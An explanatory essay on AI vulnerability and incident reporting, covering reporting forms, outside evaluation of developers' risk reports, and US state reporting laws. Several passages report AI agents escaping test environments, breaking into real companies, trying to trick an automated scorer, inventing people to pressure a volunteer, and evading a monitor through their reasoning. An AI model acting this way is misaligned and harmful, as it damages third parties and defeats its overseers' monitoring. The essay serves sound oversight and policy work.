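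Reciprocity could also leave out the developer who most needs a warning. A small laboratory with a downloadable model might have nothing to contribute, and so never learn that its model has a dangerous flaw that larger companies have already fixed in their own. It would be better to warn anyone whose model is affected and require reciprocity only for the wider exchange of test results.

Competitors might also treat evidence of an impressive dangerous capability as a target to match. This is a good reason to withhold how the model acquired it, while still telling them what to test for and how to defend against it. O'Brien and colleagues found that in 2024 companies rarely shared test results with each other, partly because they feared leaks and weren't sure that antitrust law allowed it.

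### One report for several companies

Independent researchers often don't know where to send a report. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers had not heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT. Some people instead post on social media about ways to get around a model's safeguards.

The survey covered four channels run by three leading developers. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are platforms that handle bug reports for other companies.

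| Channel | What it accepts | Can reporters be anonymous? | Required fields | Does it allow public disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | No |

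The categories that companies use to sort reports can be confusing. Google, for example, defines four kinds of attack on a model through its instructions, but its vulnerability programme accepts only three of them, and reports about forbidden content go elsewhere. Smaller companies may have no reporting programme.

A researcher who finds the same flaw in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and wants to report it to all three companies and CERT, has to fill in four forms with a total of at least 30 required fields. Reporting it to only one company may not alert the others, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw.

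In 2025, Longpre and several of the same colleagues called for a standard report form, a shared system for distributing reports, and company disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers. FLARE-AI, which they designed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, is their attempt to build the form and the distribution system.

The form's first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it, so researchers who answer yes to the third question leave the normal process and are directed to the appropriate authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but researchers can fill in up to 30.

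Some of the optional details matter a lot to the company that has to repair the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's exact version and whether the researcher reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest. Recipients also want to know whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act, but only CERT's and Google's forms include this question.

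FLARE-AI can then suggest companies, coordinators and databases that may need the report, and send it to the ones the researcher chooses. It produces a machine-readable version, so recipients don't have to copy the details into their own systems. Researchers can also download the report and send it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers looking for unfixed flaws.

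This seems a good way to report a flaw in several companies' chatbots. It is riskier for a dangerous capability, because the suggested recipients can include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive. The chemistry team should probably send its report only to the developer and one trusted official, and let that official decide who else needs it, since each extra recipient could leak it.

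Nobody yet knows how much the system helps. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and Longpre and colleagues fixed the problems this revealed. But they have not measured whether people report more flaws with the system or whether companies repair them faster. The number of reports and the speed of repairs could easily depend more on how many staff a company assigns to reading reports than on the form.

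### Legal protection for outside researchers

Someone who tests a model's safeguards may break its terms of service, even if they report everything they find. The company could close their account or sue them. In computer security, companies often reduce this risk with a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules. The 2025 proposal would have AI companies make the same promise for a broad range of flaws, so that a researcher who found a dangerous answer would be protected much like one who found a security hole.

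The usual argument against such a promise is that bad actors could claim to be researchers. A company can partly deal with that by setting rules in advance, such as a ban on looking at other customers' data and a duty to report promptly. The company could still act against anyone who broke these rules. The promise would also protect few bad actors, because people who plan to misuse a model are unlikely to send the company a report.

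A bigger weakness is that a safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and it doesn't protect a researcher who tests a rival's model for the same flaw. Under the clearinghouse proposal, the government would therefore provide legal protection for reports as well. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues still described safe harbours as essential, but acknowledged that better reporting systems don't resolve difficult questions about researchers' liability.

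A reporting channel does not guarantee researchers legal protection. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all accept vulnerability reports, but if a programme excludes some kind of safety problem, its legal protections may not cover work on that problem either. Researchers need to read the terms before they start, because reporting work that broke the rules gives the company evidence against them.

### What outsiders can learn from developers' own reports

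Outside researchers can report only what their access lets them find. Developers have internal test results, unreleased models and records of what went wrong, and some now publish long risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed.

A company will sometimes publish safety findings that make it look bad. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the 186-page public version of a report in which Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier that it had previously failed to notice. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses other awkward admissions, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

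METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, then read the private version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm had probably been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

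The private version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider could have read all 186 pages, reached the right conclusion about the overall risk and still trusted the monitoring too much. This mistake will matter more as models improve, because a company can't keep relying on its models being too weak to cause a disaster.

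METR had limited freedom in this review. It saw only the written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

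Giving METR better access has not always given the public more evidence. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

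Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions, to avoid helping other developers move faster. It let METR disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence withheld. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because information about research speed is more commercially sensitive than information about the risk of a model misbehaving.

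Public and private versions of a report can also leave different impressions without contradicting each other. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic wrote about its research speed in August. In the public report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. Readers of the public sentence would reasonably think Anthropic was more certain than it was.

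METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives them. The criticism predates the October announcement, but the new terms don't fully answer it. METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its access to companies. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

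However, outside review has already uncovered some mistakes, and it can make a company look more carefully even when the evaluator has no power to punish it. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public text. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while preparing material for METR, the company came across records that its own search had missed and found a fourth case of Claude breaking into a real system.

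A clearinghouse could make such reviews more useful without forcing companies to publish their secrets. Under the 2024 proposal, contracted evaluators, among others, could report to it. If the law protected those reports, METR could send officials the evidence it isn't allowed to publish, and someone with legal authority could decide whether Anthropic's interpretation was right.

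## Reporting incidents that occur during AI research

Incident reports concern harm or near misses that have already happened, rather than harm that a dangerous capability might cause. Someone outside the laboratory may therefore need to change their passwords or get medical help, and the people best placed to report the incident may also be to blame for it. In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of what went wrong, but the public learned of the Meta and Google cases from journalists.

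### How the testing incidents came out

The tests measured how well a model could attack computer systems, which developers want to know before they release it. OpenAI's case was the largest. In July, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment. Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and announced it on July 16. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents, and it publicly accepted responsibility on July 21.

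That was only a day after OpenAI found the evidence, but there had been earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents going online without permission about two months before the announcement. On June 27 a security tool flagged agents moving through the network, and on-call staff decided the test could continue.

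The first announcement from OpenAI (2026) mentioned none of this, though the company may not yet have made the connection. It also explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. OpenAI later asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had asked the groups to examine only July 7 to 13, which excluded the missed warnings. OpenAI's August report covered the warnings but left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

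OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on July 23, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next. In one, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. In another, it published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. In the third, it broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on July 27 and went public on July 30. It had reached two by then, and neither had noticed anything.

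Anthropic came across the fourth incident, which happened in January, while preparing records for METR in August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. It disclosed the incident on September 9 and said it had notified everyone affected. It withheld the organisations' names and, to protect them, most of the records of what Claude did.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and used this to distinguish them from OpenAI's. By September it had concluded that its models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said, and that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. Speed was the right priority, since the organisations needed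 to know about the break-ins within days, but a quick first report doesn't need to include an explanation, especially one that favours the company writing it.

Meta and Google had used the same outside tester as Anthropic, Irregular. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the news site The Information broke the story that a Meta model had hacked another company. Meta confirmed it in early August. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Meta blamed an error in Irregular's setup and promised a full report after its investigation. Meta did not name the hacked company. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

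Google's case took longer to become public. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Gemini got into three organisations' systems in May. Irregular told the affected AI developers in late July, and the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the incident on September 18. Google then said that it had made sure the three organisations knew, and that Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

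The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes how an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused. A security alarm went off on July 28, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. AISI told GitHub, the website that hosted the project, helped it notify the users involved, and published an account on August 4. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts, in 10 of 122 test runs. It also admitted that nobody had been monitoring the agents live and that it had not reconsidered its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

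In the table, discovery means the day the organisation identified the incident or, for Meta and Google, the notice from Irregular.

| Case | Began | Time to discovery | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 8 | 12 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first three | April onwards | Up to 3 or 4 months | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | About 7 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | About a week |
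| Google | May | 2 to 3 months | About 7 weeks |
| AISI | July 25 | 3 days | 7 days |

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the delay in the last column, and most of the delay at OpenAI and Anthropic came before discovery. Better monitoring would help more, but it is difficult. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the malicious software case, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat the situation as not real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

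These cases are also good evidence for publishing incidents. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed its incident publicly, and Irregular warned the other developers at about the time Anthropic contacted it. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, some of the other organisations might still not know that anyone had broken in.

### The Zurich experiment

AI research can also harm people. Over about four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers wanted to test how persuasive AI could be, and nobody on the forum knew they were part of a study. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.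 The researchers also had a language model guess users' age, sex and politics from their past posts and tailor its arguments to them.

The experiment became known because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it in March 2025, after it had finished. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members on April 26. They objected that the study had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, and that the researchers had switched from general to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee.

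In 2024 the committee had warned the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised them to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The committee promised stricter reviews, but it judged the risks to users to be minimal and thought that blocking publication would be disproportionate. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

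The committee had no good way of knowing that most users suffered little harm, though it may have been right. People can't report distress from an experiment they don't know about, whereas researchers in an ordinary trial ask participants how they are throughout. When a study depends on deception, someone independent should watch for harm while it runs, and the researchers should have to tell the participants directly at the end. The Zurich team told the moderators, who then had to tell everyone else.

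A rule requiring researchers to report changes of plan might have helped even more. The researchers decided midway to switch to personalised arguments, so they could have reported the change before it affected anyone.

### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

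In response, the US created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the confidential NASA scheme that gives pilots limited immunity for honest mistakes. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it too. Analysts ask for more information when needed, alert the authorities to urgent hazards, and put anonymised reports in a public database. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it as proof that the person reported in time.

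Accidents must be reported to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board. Aviation therefore has one channel for learning from mistakes and another for investigating accidents, and pilots know which to use.

In 2026, AI testing had a problem similar to United's. Several developers had the same faulty test setup, and none could learn from another's near miss until someone made it public. A confidential channel between developers and testers might have helped them catch the fault in the spring, but only if somebody had noticed it, and apparently nobody had.

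Confidentiality is harder to provide in a small research group than in aviation. A pilot who lands on the wrong runway can stay anonymous among thousands of others, but in a laboratory of six people, everyone will know who set up the test. Reports should therefore go to someone outside the group, such as a research integrity officer, who can remove identifying details before sharing the lesson. A university can also adopt a "just culture" policy of not disciplining researchers for honest mistakes, but it can't promise that a company hacked during an experiment won't sue.

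### What clinical trials do with harm

Clinical trials have a better system than aviation for deciding how quickly to report. Researchers record adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. Cancer trials commonly grade each event's intensity from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). Researchers judge seriousness separately, by outcomes such as death, hospitalization or lasting disability, so a severe headache might be grade 3 without being serious.

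In US drug trials, investigators must tell the sponsor about a serious event immediately. If the event is also unexpected and the drug may have caused it, the sponsor generally has 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration, or seven if the event was fatal or life-threatening. Sponsors report what they know and send more information later. This approach would have suited Anthropic, which had solid facts about the break-ins within days but needed weeks to understand them.

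An AI research group could adapt the grades as follows. The suggested deadlines run from the moment somebody suspects an incident.

| Grade | Example | First report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contained | An agent tries to go online and a firewall stops it | Group's log, reviewed monthly |
| 2. Near miss outside the laboratory | A volunteer rejects an agent's malicious code | Outside contact, within 3 days |
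| 3. Actual harm | A model copies a company's customer data, or a chatbot distresses a participant | Pause the work; tell the contact and those affected within 24 hours |
| 4. Danger to life or essential services | A model disrupts a hospital's systems | Stop the work; tell those affected and the authorities at once |

Anthropic found its three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations on the Monday. Under this scheme it would have had to contact them on the Saturday. The two-day delay probably didn't matter here, because the break-ins were already old, but it could matter a lot if stolen passwords still worked.

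Clinical trials grade events by what happened to the participant, so an event that nearly killed someone but left them unharmed might not count at all. This approach would suit AI research poorly, because near misses may be the most informative events involving AI agents. AISI stated that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A research group should therefore raise an incident's grade by one if only luck prevented something worse.

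### The main design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (November 2025) reviews research on incident reporting and compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries. It identifies seven choices in designing an AI incident reporting system: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, what types of incident count, how far the risk must have materialised, how to enforce reporting, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

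The goal of a reporting system affects nearly every other part of its design. A system meant to help people learn needs frank reports, including embarrassing ones about events that harmed nobody. A system meant to hold people responsible needs names and some power to compel answers, which will make reports less frank. Aviation runs two systems, one with compulsory reports of actual harm and one with voluntary, protected reports of near misses. This approach seems best for AI research as well.

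It is not obvious who should report an incident. In Anthropic's cases, the developer, the tester and the hacked organisation could all have reported, but the hacked organisations that Anthropic reached did not know they had been hacked. Irregular knew the most about how many developers had the same problem. A system that accepted reports only from developers would have relied on each company to admit its own mistake, so it would make sense to require outside testers to report too.

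Incidents could be reported to a regulator, which can order a company to stop, or to a body without such powers, which will probably hear about more near misses. AISI doesn't regulate companies and has the technical expertise to receive reports about AI agents. But relying on a body that also runs tests is difficult, because AISI would have been reporting its own incident to itself.

The types of incident should cover both the Zurich experiment and a hacked server, though different people may need to read the reports, since a security specialist would be little help to a distressed Reddit user. The threshold for reporting near misses needs more care. AI agents very often try things they shouldn't, and if a group had to report every blocked attempt, the recipient would soon stop reading the reports. A log with a monthly review is enough for blocked attempts.

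Anonymous reporting helps junior staff, who may be the first to notice a problem and the most afraid to raise it, but nobody can ask an anonymous reporter a follow-up question. NASA's system avoids this by collecting the reporter's name at first and removing it later. People stop sending reports if nothing comes of them, so a recipient should at least tell the reporter what it did and warn others who have the same problem.

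### What an incident report should contain

Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed standard components for incident reports in *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025). Each report would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context and circumstances. Readers could then compare incidents from different companies without having to interpret blog posts written in different styles.

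Records of research incidents would be more useful if they also included when and how someone discovered the event, what the report leaves out, and a column for later corrections. The sample below uses Anthropic's case of the company that shared a name with a fictional target, and its grade comes from the scheme above.

| Component | First report, July 2026 | Update, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
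| Type | Incident: unauthorised access to a real company during a test | No change |
| Dates | Between April and July; found July 24 | No change |
| Harm | Model took passwords and similar credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Grade | 3 | 3 |
| Affected | One company, name withheld; possibly its users | Anthropic has notified all affected parties |
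| System | Claude Opus 4.7, without the safeguards of the public version | No change |
| Circumstances | Four runs of a hacking exercise built by an outside tester; prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a setup error left access open | No change |
| Cause | Under investigation | Setup error, and recklessness by the model, which knew the company was real but did not check that it had permission |
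| Action taken | Tests halted on July 23; outside tester told | New monitoring and stricter requirements for testers |
| Left out | Company's name; full record of the runs | Same |
| To follow up | How many people's data? | Can the company restore the deleted records? |

The first column uses the facts in Anthropic's July post but gives no cause. The harm row shows why the update matters. Anyone who read only the July version would think the model had looked at and copied some data, and would have no reason to ask the company about its backups.

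A report like this contains nothing that would help an attacker, since it describes what the model achieved but not how. The company and the tester would need a second, technical document, which they could keep confidential. Separating the two would also let a developer send the first page to an outside body within a day, without waiting for lawyers to review hundreds of pages of records.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

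Several public databases collect AI incidents. Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, whose editors check the submissions and link them to published reports, mostly news stories. Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, counted 233 incidents in that database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news and AI to summarise them.

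Researchers can use these databases to find precedents. Someone planning a hacking test could look up earlier tests and learn to check that the internet connection is really off. The databases can also show that a kind of harm exists, which is sometimes enough to persuade an ethics committee to ask about it.

Incident databases are much worse at showing how common an incident is. The 56% rise could mean that AI caused more harm, that people used it more, or that journalists had become more interested. The databases also don't record how many times a system ran without trouble, but research groups have this information. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about one in 12. The two rates aren't comparable, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted failed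 attempts. But a database that lists each case as one incident would not show the difference at all.

The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for the Meta case, both dated August 6, which give conflicting accounts of the harm. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) states that the model altered another company's internal systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Researchers using the monitor would count the case twice if they counted entries, and would have to choose between the two accounts if they studied severity. Meta's statement was very short, so the news reports behind the entries had little information to draw on.

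Incidents in research are especially likely to be missing from press coverage. Without OpenAI's announcement, the press would not have covered any of Anthropic's four cases, because nobody outside knew about them. Near misses rarely make news even when the people involved publish them. For example, METR (2026) described how attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. Other small research groups could learn from this, but it would be hard to turn into a news story.

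Research groups could fill part of this gap by sending short reports directly to a database, including near misses and the number of test runs. The public entry could leave out names. The Zurich experiment would have been easy to report this way because the researchers knew exactly how many comments they had posted. Somebody would still have to persuade groups to report events that only they know about, and a database run by volunteers cannot offer NASA's immunity or require reports as a regulator can.

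## What the law requires, and which research it leaves out

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents to the state, and the European Union also has reporting requirements. California's law took effect in January 2026 and was first seriously tested that summer, when AI models broke into outside organisations' systems. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report even the attack on Hugging Face. The laws also do not cover almost anyone who does research with AI but doesn't train very large models.

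### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing itself, so a university that downloads a huge model and fine-tunes it is apparently not covered. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies currently fall under the law.

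Every frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

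A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

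The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. None of these items specifically covers who was harmed or whether anyone has warned them. Developers can amend a report later.

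Members of the public can use the same reporting system, so an outside researcher can also report a critical safety incident. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large developers also have to send the office confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. California's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries or to incident reports. From January 1, 2027, the office must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Anonymising them may be difficult with so few companies. For example, if a summary mentioned hundreds of agents attacking a company that hosts AI models, most readers would know whose agents they were.

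The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue therefore must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity is probably the bigger deterrent.

### Why the testing incidents fell outside the definition

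*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state thought the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. The law's definition mostly supports this, although one part is arguable.

The part about model weights is the easiest to rule out, because the models attacked other organisations' systems and nobody reported an injury caused by stolen weights.

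Loss of control is a closer fit. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge, which most people would call losing control of them. But the law also requires death or bodily injury, and there were no reports of either. The same is true of the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

The incidents also resembled a catastrophic risk in every respect except size. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks among the kinds of conduct it covers, and property includes intangible property, so Claude's deletion of records could count as damage. But the attack would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. On the ordinary reading, a catastrophic risk hasn't occurred until the harm passes one of those thresholds.

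That leaves deception, where I think OpenAI's case could be argued either way. The agents' attempt to trick the automatic scorer could count as deceiving OpenAI, and the exception for tests may not apply, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, not their willingness to deceive it. But a scorer isn't obviously a safety control, and someone would have to show that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

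The case for deception is weaker in the Anthropic and AISI incidents. Anthropic blamed its incidents on a faulty setup and a reckless model, not on a model trying to deceive Anthropic. AISI's agent did use deception, but against an outside volunteer rather than the model's developer. SB 53 also would not have required AISI to report the incident unless AISI had trained a frontier model.

Whether SB 53 requires a report depends mainly on how severe the harm is. The law doesn't exclude testing in general, and the report form asks about internal use. An incident in which a model killed someone during a test could be reportable, but one in which it broke into ten companies without hurting anyone probably would not be.

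The 15-day deadline would have made little difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, which first went public within a week of finding the evidence. But Google heard from the outside tester in late July, so it would have had to report by about mid-August. That is roughly a month before the public heard about Gemini, though the report would have been confidential.

The developer is also the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. If it decides the incident doesn't, it reports nothing, and the state may never get a chance to disagree. Officials could assess the Hugging Face attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made it public.

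### What California may change

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours some incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The bill might well have covered the Hugging Face attack, though lawyers could still have argued about whether the risk had increased.

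*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, too, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the attack. This is welcome, but OpenAI had already accepted responsibility publicly, so a wider reporting duty would be less of a burden to it than to a rival with an undisclosed incident.

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived the vetoed bill's idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

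The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. They appear in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and include:

- wider incident reporting
- baseline safety standards set by the state
- independent testing during training, development and deployment
- state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- state power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors

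None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill in December that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone wouldn't cover a break-in that injured nobody, but Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents like the recent ones. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of those incidents were reportable under current law, a less definite view than state officials took.

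SB 53's process for updating its definitions wouldn't fix this problem, because it doesn't cover "critical safety incident". Every year from January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, has the most useful proposals for the definition. It recommends that developers report near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which records developers must keep, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The protection matters because, under a wider definition, companies would have to report embarrassing events they could otherwise keep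 private. Legislators would still need to exclude routine blocked attempts from the definition.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on January 1, 2027. Their reporting rules are stricter than California's in some ways, but all three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

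| State | Duty-holder | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Frontier developer, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same definition | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
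| Illinois | Frontier developer | Same definition | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one has occurred | State emergency agency and attorney general |

All three also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life. The 72-hour deadline is better than California's because it is shorter and can start earlier. A company can argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation is finished, but it can have reason to believe one has occurred well before then.

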